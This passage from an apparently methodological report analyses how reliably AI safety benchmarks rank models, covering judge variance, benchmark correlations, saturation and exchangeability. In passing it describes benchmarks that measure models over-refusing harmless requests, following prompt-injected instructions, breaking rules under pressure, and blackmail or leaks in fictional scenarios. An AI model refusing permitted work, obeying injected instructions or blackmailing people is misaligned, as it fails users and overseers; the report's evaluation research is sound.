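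Pairing and averaging can make a large difference on a short benchmark. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives the difference that two models with about 50 percent accuracy need for statistical significance at the 5 percent level:

| Comparison | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 |
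| Paired, averaging many answers | 2–4 |

For the same total number of answers, new questions still reduce error more than repeated answers to existing ones. If prediction noise is twice data noise, four answers per question reduce the standard error by 37 percent, and even unlimited answers reduce it by only 55 percent. Four times as many questions, with one answer each, reduce it by 50 percent. Repeats therefore make sense mainly after a benchmark has run out of questions. Making the answers less random is no substitute for adding questions. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, most of the noise was prediction noise at a high sampling temperature and data noise at a low one, but the total was about the same.

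All these tests have right and wrong answers, and Wang did not check whether the ratios hold for other kinds of evaluation. Wang also warns that averaging a test of about 100 questions with one of about 10,000 probably gives a worse result than using the long test alone. This is a good reason not to average two tests of the same thing, but a short safety benchmark may cover a risk that the long one misses. In the example above, item error is only a fifth of benchmark error at 100 items, the length of SimpleSafetyTests.

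### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

Data noise matters only if a claim goes beyond the questions in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to those. The percentage of correct answers can estimate either, but the error bars should differ because prediction noise affects both, while data noise affects only generalized accuracy.

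Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the study, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Logistic models like those described earlier can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions.

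The study also shows why an evaluator should measure both kinds of noise before deciding how to reduce them. A set of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. When the models judged whether arguments were logically valid, the questions differed less in difficulty and the models were less consistent from one attempt to the next, so repeated runs would help more on that task.

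Generalized accuracy still applies only to questions similar to those in the benchmark. On XSTest, it would cover other prompts of the same kind, but not a benchmark of excessive refusal written by other researchers and scored by different rules. Narrow intervals for generalized accuracy on five safety benchmarks are therefore no evidence that a sixth would rank the models the same way.

### Judges

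Solomon Messing of New York University measured the error from judges on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which also funded the work. For *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing collected four models' responses to 36 AILuminate prompts from 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. Dropping three refusals left 141 prompt–response pairs as the study's items. Three judges graded each pair as safe or unsafe eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three sampling temperatures. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12.

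The variance of the average safety rate divides as follows ("prompt" here means the wording of the judge's instructions):

| Source | Share of variance of the mean | More items reduce it | More judges reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% | No | Yes |
| Item differences within hazard categories | 20.8% | Yes | No |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% | No | Yes |
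| Everything else | 6.3% | Partly | Partly |

Doubling the number of items would remove about a fifth of this variance, while doubling the number of judges would remove more than a third.

The judges disagreed mostly about particular responses. In an April 2026 version of the paper, item × judge was the largest component of the variance of single verdicts, at 43.9 percent. The shares in the table imply that differences in the judges' general strictness made up less than 1 percent. But averaging over 141 items nearly eliminates disagreements about single responses without reducing differences in strictness, so those differences cause most of the error in the average.

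Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. In the April version, the full design cut it by only another 3 percent, at 120 times the cost. If the published shares refer to the average over all five prompts and three judges, using nine times as many items with one prompt and one judge would have cut the standard error by only about 8 percent.

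These figures describe the precision of an average rather than the reliability of a ranking. Messing averages over the responses of all four models, so a judge's general strictness counts as error. The analysis doesn't estimate the model × judge interaction, which would change the order of the models. The results are therefore more relevant to a pass mark than to a leaderboard.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, provide evidence about rankings. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and the same five models graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the averages from three of the judges, with 95 percent margins of error, and the mean over all five:

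| Model | GPT-5.2 as judge | Llama 3.3 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Mean of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.20 ± 0.12 | 8.98 ± 0.08 | **8.68 ± 0.10** | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | **8.67 ± 0.12** | 8.81 ± 0.11 | 8.49 ± 0.13 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.91 ± 0.13 | **9.06 ± 0.06** | 8.52 ± 0.13 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.90 ± 0.20 | 8.71 ± 0.11 | 7.26 ± 0.22 | 7.86 |
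| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.09 ± 0.20 | 8.39 ± 0.16 | 5.99 ± 0.23 | 7.13 |

Each of these judges puts a different model first. With one judge and one answer per question, the choice of judge accounts for more than 94 percent of the variance in a model's score. Part of that variance comes from differences in the judges' overall strictness, which don't affect the ranking. Applying the formulas from the worked example to all 25 averages separates strictness from disagreement about particular models. The variance components are about 0.43 for models, 0.34 for judges and 0.33 for model × judge, so G is about 0.57 with one judge, 0.73 with two and 0.87 with five. These values are rough because there are only five models.

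Model × judge error limits a composite's reliability in the same way as model × scaffold error. If the same two judges grade every benchmark, only adding judges can reduce this error.

More judges need not mean more verdicts. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of using five verdicts per question, repeating each 5,000 times, and counted how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice:

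| Use of five verdicts per question | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge grades five answers | 51% |
| A random judge grades each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges grade one answer | 27% |
| Five judges in rotation grade one answer each | 20% |

If each question gets only one verdict, different judges can score different questions. On MindEval, a test of mental-health support that includes safety in its score, using a single judge changed which model ranked first in 20 percent of repetitions, while the other three methods never changed it.

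Rotation removes a judge's average deviation from the panel, but not a bias the whole panel shares. Zhu and colleagues also treat the five judges as fixed, so their formula gives zero judge error when all five take part. Messing's intervals allow for judges and prompts beyond those used, so some error remains no matter how many verdicts the three judges give.

### Prompts, judges and runs in one design

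A November 2026 tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a design that varies all three. It uses simulated ratings of 120 requests in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three language models grade each request five times under each of four wordings of the same scoring guide. The language models are the judges here, so the numbers don't apply directly to a safety suite.

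Repeated runs with the same judge and wording agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) between 0.91 and 0.94. But G was only 0.74 for a single rating when the claim covered other judges and wordings:

| Prompts × judges × runs | Ratings per request | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
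| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Three judges give a higher G than five runs of one judge and cost less. The largest source of error was disagreement between judges about which requests were better, and rerunning one judge can't reduce that. In the 4 × 3 × 1 design, G would be 0.98 if the claim covered only those three judges.

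The simulation also deliberately made the language models score longer requests higher than human raters did, by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. None of the reliability or agreement statistics revealed this bias. Because all the judges shared it, it increased the apparent differences between requests and so raised G.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The best balance between benchmarks and items depends on their costs. Let $c_b$ be the cost of setting up another benchmark, and $c_i$ the cost of running and grading one more item for all the models. For a fixed budget, the ranking error is smallest when each benchmark has

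$$n_i = \sqrt{\frac{c_b}{c_i} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{mi:b,e}}{\sigma^2_{mb}}}$$

items, and the rest of the money goes to more benchmarks. With the variances from the first example, that is about 100 items if a new benchmark costs as much as running 500 items, and about 320 if it costs as much as running 5,000. A benchmark with tens of thousands of items, like BBQ, is far beyond this point unless the evaluator needs them for another purpose, such as comparing results for different social groups.

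Within each benchmark, a good default is to collect one answer per model to each item and one verdict on each answer, rotating several judges and prompt wordings across items. Every model should get the same wording and judge on a given item, so that a strict judge doesn't penalize only some models. The wordings should differ only in ways that don't change the task or the scoring rule. Rotation adds no model calls, though someone has to write and check the wordings. Repeated runs are the lowest priority, except in a pilot study, where the analyst needs some of them to separate the model × item interaction from chance.

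A pilot can show where this default is wrong. The analyst can use its variance components to spend the next part of the budget where it removes the most error per dollar. For instance, if one judge's preferences cause more ranking error than the choice of benchmarks, the analyst should add a second judge before adding another benchmark.

Narrow error bars alongside unstable rankings are a sign that the evaluation budget was misallocated. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. With one language-model judge and one prompt, nominal 95 percent intervals were reasonably accurate at 100 comparisons. At 2,000, they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 percent of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result from that one judge and prompt.

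The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, also reflect only repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. For four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, these intervals don't overlap. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Evaluators can use existing data to check whether a ranking depends on particular benchmarks, judges or prompts by leaving out one at a time and recalculating the ranking. If models whose error bars are far apart change places, adding items or runs will narrow the bars without making the ranking more stable.

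## Whether safety benchmarks rank models alike

The number of benchmarks a composite needs depends mainly on how similarly the benchmarks rank models by safety. The projection of 48 benchmarks for a G of 0.8 is based on an average correlation of about 0.08, measured on five models and four benchmarks. Five studies from 2026 compared benchmark results using more models, more benchmarks or both. They did not calculate G, but the Spearman–Brown formula can convert their correlations into the number of benchmarks needed.

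### Agreement between benchmarks with the same aim

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They used each benchmark's documentation to sort the safety benchmarks into seven concepts: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. They excluded eight benchmarks, four because the top and median models scored almost the same and four because the scores mainly reflected whether a model followed the answer format. They then calculated the Spearman correlation for every pair of the remaining benchmarks. This correlation compares two rankings of the same models and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

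Tests of reasoning or knowledge mostly ranked the models alike, but safety benchmarks often did not, even when they were meant to measure the same concept. Within the refusal, safety detection and bias categories, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also predicted which individual items a model would pass, first from one ability shared by both benchmarks and then from a separate ability for each. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate abilities should barely improve the predictions. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.012 for pairs within a capability concept and 0.032 for pairs within a safety concept.

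The refusal group includes plain harmful requests, jailbreak attacks, requests in several languages and a set of multiple-choice questions. Benchmarks with more similar content can agree much better. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 across 134 models between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks, with a separate jailbreak test. After adjustment for general knowledge, the correlation across 19 models was 0.72, though the 95 percent interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

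If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.89, one benchmark would be enough for a G of 0.8. But that result would apply only to other benchmarks of harmful requests, and including such near-duplicates in a wider suite makes the suite's projected reliability too optimistic.

### One safety ability or three

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. They used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark from the items it passed, allowing some items to be harder or more informative than others. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data to look for a smaller number of underlying tendencies that could explain the correlations between these abilities.

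One factor explained 47 percent of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. The three factors group the benchmarks like this:

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
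| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness, in reverse |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
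| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests safely | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65, so models that are strict in one respect tend to be strict in the other. Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost uncorrelated (0.01). The exact number of factors is uncertain, because one standard criterion favoured two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider the finding of at least two factors robust, and a single factor fitted the data badly by every criterion they used.

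A first factor that explains 47 percent of the variance is not enough for a composite, because HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard lie at opposite ends of refusal strictness. Averaging them cancels much of what they have in common.

### Reversing scores before averaging

OR-Bench-Hard scores correlate negatively with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found the same negative relationship between their refusal and over-refusal groups, and modeling the two as separate abilities improved their predictions more than it did for any other combination (by 0.062).

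Psychologists often meet this problem in questionnaires. If high scores on most questions mean more anxiety but a high score on "I am usually calm" means less, they reverse the scores for that question before adding up the total. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise reversed OR-Bench-Hard. The next table gives the average correlations they found for several composites. The last column applies the Spearman–Brown formula, assuming that the composite gives every benchmark the same spread.

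| Composite | Average correlation | Benchmarks for G = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 2 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 3 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 4 |
| All eight, none reversed | 0.10 | 36 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, none reversed | −0.18 | No finite number |

Reversing one of the three benchmarks therefore changes the projection from "impossible" to two benchmarks. The reversal also helped the composite of all eight. The ranking from 25 randomly chosen items correlated at 0.65 with the full ranking before the reversal and 0.82 after it, a larger gain than any of the more sophisticated methods of choosing items achieved.

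However, the reversed composite no longer measures what most people would call safety. Consider three imaginary models with perfect or zero scores:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Plain mean | Mean with OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only harmful requests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

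After the reversal, a model that refuses everything gets full marks and ranks above one that makes no mistakes. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard therefore suits an analyst who wants to measure how strict models are. An analyst who wants to reward models for telling harmful requests from harmless ones should keep the original scoring and accept that the plain mean is much less reliable. In a questionnaire, reversing a badly oriented question only corrects the direction of the scale. Here both directions are deliberate, because developers designed over-refusal benchmarks to penalize the same caution that refusal benchmarks reward.

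Reversing the scores on benchmarks that correlate negatively with the rest can raise the composite's reliability, so analysts should decide whether higher or lower scores count as safer on each benchmark before they look at the correlations.

### Kendall's W and four benchmarks of agents

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested twelve models on four benchmarks in which models act through tools. AgentHarm gives them harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide hostile instructions in the data they read, an attack called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench puts them under pressure to meet a target by breaking rules. These are some of the unsafe rates, where higher is worse:

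| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Grok 4.20 has the worst results of all the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the best on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement across all four benchmarks by calculating Kendall's W for the 11 models with complete results. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so the rankings agreed no better than random ones would.

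To calculate W, an analyst adds up each model's ranks over all *m* benchmarks. If the benchmarks agree perfectly, these sums are as far apart as they can be. W is the variance of the sums divided by that maximum. Let *v* be the variance of the ranks on one benchmark and $\bar r$ the average rank correlation between benchmarks. The variance of the sums is then $mv + m(m-1)\bar r v$, and its maximum is $m^2v$, so

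$$W = \frac{1 + (m-1)\bar r}{m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar r = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

The conversion is exact if no models tie. With four benchmarks and a W of 0.10, the average correlation is (0.4 − 1)/3 = −0.2. The next table gives other values for four benchmarks:

| Kendall's W | Average rank correlation | Benchmarks for G = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.20 | No finite number |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | No finite number |
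| 0.40 | 0.20 | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 3 |

W runs from 0 to 1, but four unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.25, so a W of 0.10 leans toward disagreement. When the average correlation is negative, the estimated variance component for models is also negative, and the projected reliability never reaches any target, no matter how many benchmarks are added.

A larger suite would not necessarily disagree as much as these four benchmarks did. Since W can't be negative, the average correlation among *m* benchmarks can't be lower than −1/(*m* − 1). This limit is exactly −0.2 for six benchmarks and higher for seven, so any seven must agree more than these four did. The result means only that the four share no visible ranking from which to project to a larger suite.

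The figure of −0.2 is also less precise than it looks, because ten of the 11 models tie at 0.00 on InjecAgent. Recalculating W from the rounded scores gives 0.15 to 0.19, depending on how one treats ties, and an average correlation of about −0.1, which leads to the same conclusion.

A more important question is whether the AgentDojo scores are reversed. A score of 1.00 means that every attack succeeded, yet the three models with that score resisted every attack on InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. Li and colleagues consider the 1.00s genuine, arguing that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. They also found that rankings agreed well across four of AgentDojo's simulated workspaces, but the rankings would agree equally well if every score were reversed. They calculated the attack rate by subtracting a security score from 1. If that security score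 already counted successful attacks, the AgentDojo ranking would need reversing. The average correlation would then be about 0.4, and six benchmarks would be enough for a G of 0.8. The W of 0.10 depends on the direction of these scores, so it is worth checking the raw data before relying on it.

### How a correlation can vanish

Wang and colleagues also compared agent benchmarks, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They obtained results for 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which asks a model to judge whether a recorded agent run was unsafe. The three benchmarks rank the models very differently. In this selection, higher is safer, and the R-Judge column gives the share of harmless runs that the model correctly called harmless:

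| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Across the first seven models tested, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between recognizing harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

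Even 18 models leave a lot of uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues removed one developer's models at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. If two benchmarks are in truth unrelated, 95 percent of the correlations that researchers would observe fall within these limits:

| Models tested | Range for unrelated benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| 7 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| 18 | −0.47 to 0.47 |
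| 53 | −0.27 to 0.27 |
| 134 | −0.17 to 0.17 |

The limits assume normally distributed scores and independent models, so they are too narrow for groups that contain several models from one family. With 18 models, the data can't distinguish a correlation of zero from one of 0.3. If the correlation were 0.3, ten benchmarks would be enough for a G of 0.8.

The other two pairs correlated at +0.30 (R-Judge and InjecAgent) and −0.33 (InjecAgent and AgentHarm), so the average of the three is almost zero. Having too few items can't explain this, because Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into random halves, compared the halves, and estimated a reliability of at least 0.96 for each full benchmark. Item error pulls correlations toward zero, and dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for it. Here that would change −0.33 to about −0.34.

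### Scoring format

Benchmarks may also agree because they are scored the same way. Desai and colleagues divided their benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers that a language model judges. They tested how well a shared concept and a shared format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. Both predicted higher correlation, but the coefficient for format was about twice as large (0.275 versus 0.138). When they reduced the formats to two, judged by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted higher correlation.

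A multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other tests of refusal. BBQ's gender-bias scores were closer to its racial-bias scores than to another benchmark's gender-bias scores.

Scoring format might also explain part of the three-factor result. All four benchmarks on the refusal strictness factor use a language model as judge, and both benchmarks on the contextual harm factor use phrase matching. The other two, Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA, use neither method and group together, even though Do-Not-Answer contains harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names summarize patterns in the data and are not validated constructs. Eight benchmarks are too few to tell whether the factors reflect three kinds of behaviour or three kinds of scoring.

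The same difficulty affects the larger study, because developers of refusal benchmarks mostly chose free-form answers scored by a judge. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring refusal, bias and truthfulness each in both multiple-choice and judged form. Campbell and Fiske proposed this kind of design for psychological tests in 1959. A G-study could then include format as a facet and estimate how it interacts with models. Without that facet, a suite in which every benchmark uses a language-model judge may get a high G partly because such judges give higher scores to the way some models write.

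### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when nearly all models score close to the maximum. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the HELM Safety results of 81 models and counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect score. Even with this strict rule, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful half of XSTest, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench. Of the suite's four sets of harmful requests, only HarmBench still separates the models well.

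Saturation can make projections very misleading. For the October 2025 HELM Safety scores of six models, given at the start of this report, the composite needs 35 benchmarks to reach a G of 0.8 when the variance components are calculated from the raw scores, as is correct for a plain average. A projection from the average correlation between the five benchmarks, about 0.34, would give only eight.

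The two answers differ because correlations don't depend on how spread out the scores are, so XSTest counts as much as HarmBench. In the raw scores, HarmBench accounts for about 97 percent of the variance between models within benchmarks. Most of that variance is counted as model × benchmark interaction because scores on the other four benchmarks differ little between models. With six models and scores rounded to two decimal places, both numbers are very rough. They do show that adding more saturated benchmarks to a suite doesn't help rank models. Replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones would be more effective.

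HarmBench itself measures several abilities. Stewart and colleagues divided its items into direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A statistical model with a separate ability for each type predicted unseen responses better than any single-ability model. Its average prediction penalty was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-ability model. The advantage shrank but did not disappear when they left out the copyright items.

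A quarter of the items concern copyright. A model's result on them depends partly on which texts it memorized in training, and that has little to do with whether it refuses to help with a chemical weapon. Still, the three abilities correlate at 0.45 to 0.79, far more strongly than most pairs of safety benchmarks. More than one ability can be necessary to predict answers accurately even when the abilities rank models in broadly the same way.

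### General capability

Safety benchmarks may rank models alike because more capable models do better on all of them, rather than because those models are safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. Developers could therefore present gains in capability as progress on safety.

If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with capability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A composite of five such benchmarks would have a G of 0.83, but the universe score it measures would be capability.

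In the 2026 data of Desai and colleagues, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, which is plausible because a model can miss the answer "unknown" through poor reasoning as well as bias. BBQ is part of HELM Safety and is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for new commercial models.

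Capability can also make safety benchmarks rank models differently. Privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks correlated negatively with capability. The unsafe behaviour group includes WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, so a more knowledgeable model gets a worse safety score. An average of WMDP and BBQ therefore combines a score that capability lowers with one that it raises.

Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, and compared it with several safety scores:

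| Safety score | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, accuracy averaged over harmful and harmless runs | 20 | 0.71 (MMLU), 0.49 (GPQA) |
| R-Judge, harmless runs only | 20 | 0.16 (MMLU), 0.07 (GPQA) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 21 | 0.08 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, more models | 41 | 0.34 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | 21 | −0.44 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks, more models | 40 | −0.16 |

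The influence of capability therefore depends on the behaviour, the scoring rule and the models tested. Capability can't be the only source of agreement, because the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test remained after Wang and colleagues adjusted for it.

An analyst can use regression to remove the effect of capability from each benchmark's scores and then recalculate G. Desai and colleagues suggest a similar correction but do not apply it. The adjusted G measures only how reliably the suite shows which models are safer than their capability would predict. That suits a study of safety training, but a company choosing a model usually wants to know how it will behave, whatever the reason, so the company also needs the unadjusted G. The adjustment is incomplete if the capability tests omit relevant skills, such as tool use, which MMLU and GPQA do not test.

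### Poor measurement or several kinds of safety

Low agreement between benchmarks may mean that some of them measure safety badly, or that safety consists of several behaviours that are only weakly correlated across models. There is good evidence for both explanations, and they lead to different remedies.

R-Judge is an example of poor measurement. Its headline score combines how many unsafe runs a model catches with how often its warnings are right. A model that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues scored. On AgentHarm, a model that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the study, has the best AgentHarm score of all 18. On InjecAgent, the same model produced valid output for only 116 of 300 items. Its safety score is 12 percent if the invalid outputs count as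 successful attacks and 74 percent if they count as safe.

Flaws like these can lower the correlation between benchmarks that target the same behaviour, so correcting them could reduce the number of benchmarks needed. If better scoring raised the average correlation from 0.1 to 0.3, a G of 0.8 would require ten benchmarks instead of 36.

But better measurement would not make every pair of benchmarks agree. Two of the studies found the opposition between refusal and over-refusal, although they tested some of the same models. A likely cause is training that makes a model generally more cautious. Li and colleagues interpret their low W as a sign that misuse, prompt injection and rule-breaking under pressure are separate dimensions of safety. Desai and colleagues also do not take weak correlations as evidence that benchmarks are badly made, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions.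 If so, more accurate benchmarks would only show the differences more clearly. A single number might still be useful as an index whose parts need not agree, but its G as a measure of general safety would stay low.

The close agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench supports this second explanation, because it shows that two separately developed safety benchmarks can rank models almost identically. The evidence is weaker because both benchmarks rely on language-model judges. A team planning a composite could test the explanations on its own suite by adding, for each behaviour, a second benchmark with a different scoring format. If the two benchmarks for a behaviour disagree, the team should improve them before adding others. If they agree with each other but not with the benchmarks for other behaviours, the team should report a separate score for each behaviour.

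## Why hand-picked benchmarks are not exchangeable

The projections in the earlier sections all use the agreement among the benchmarks in a suite to predict how well they would agree with benchmarks outside it. This is safe if the suite is a random sample from a wider set. But people who build safety suites choose their benchmarks, usually for good reasons, and those reasons affect the projections.

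### What exchangeability requires

Generalizability theory can do without random sampling if the benchmarks are *exchangeable*. Let $Y_b$ be the list of every model's score on benchmark *b*, and number all the benchmarks in the wider set from 1 to *N*, including those nobody has used yet. The benchmarks are exchangeable if, for every reordering π of these numbers,

$$(Y_{\pi(1)}, \dots, Y_{\pi(N)}) \quad\text{has the same joint distribution as}\quad (Y_1, \dots, Y_N)$$

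Benchmarks are exchangeable if relabelling them would not change what the analyst expects before seeing the scores. Suppose benchmarks 1 and 2 both consist of harmful requests, and benchmark 3 tests for social bias. An analyst who knows this will expect 1 and 2 to agree more closely than 1 and 3. Swapping the labels of 2 and 3 changes that expectation, so the three are not exchangeable.

The definition is less strict than it looks. Exchangeable benchmarks may turn out to differ in difficulty, and some pairs may agree much better than others, as long as nobody could have predicted which. Their scores don't have to be independent either. (If they were, the models would have no consistent differences to measure.)

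If benchmarks are exchangeable, every pair has the same expected covariance, even when one benchmark is in the suite and the other is not. The estimated model component is the average covariance between pairs inside the suite, so under exchangeability it is also a fair estimate of how the suite covaries with benchmarks that nobody has run, which is what the projection requires. Hiding the names of the benchmarks in a suite would make them exchangeable only with each other, not with benchmarks outside the suite.

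### Random sampling, and the objection to it

The founders of generalizability theory assumed random sampling. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam pointed out in 1965 that this assumption was much weaker than that of earlier writers, who had required all conditions to have equal variances and equal correlations. In Brennan's teaching module, two versions of a test are "randomly parallel" if each uses its own random sample of conditions for at least one facet. The investigator decides which conditions belong to the universe, and other people have to judge whether that universe interests them.

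The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that treating test questions as a random sample misrepresents how people make tests. The process is "almost invariably expert selection rather than random sampling", she wrote in a passage that Shavelson and Webb reprint. She also argued that a random sample needs a population whose members one could, at least in principle, list or index, and there is no such list of possible test questions. She concluded that every facet in a theory of measurement has to be treated as fixed.

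Shavelson and Webb answer with exchangeability, a concept borrowed from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. They count a facet as random if the conditions in the study could be exchanged with conditions that were left out, even if nobody sampled the conditions. They add that, at best, the concept suggests that "random facets abound". De Finetti's theorem supports this approach mathematically, because it shows that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a single unknown distribution.

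This deals with Loevinger's second point better than her first. An analyst can judge two benchmarks to be interchangeable without a catalogue of all possible benchmarks. But expert selection is itself a reason to think the chosen benchmarks differ from the others. If a team picked XSTest because it was short and well known, the team already knows something that separates it from most of the alternatives. Shavelson and Webb also cite a looser rule from 1979, that the conditions studied should not be "very different" from the larger set, but the rule doesn't specify how different is too different. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, writes that decision makers treat scores from different *representative* samples of tasks as interchangeable, but a hand-picked suite may not be representative.

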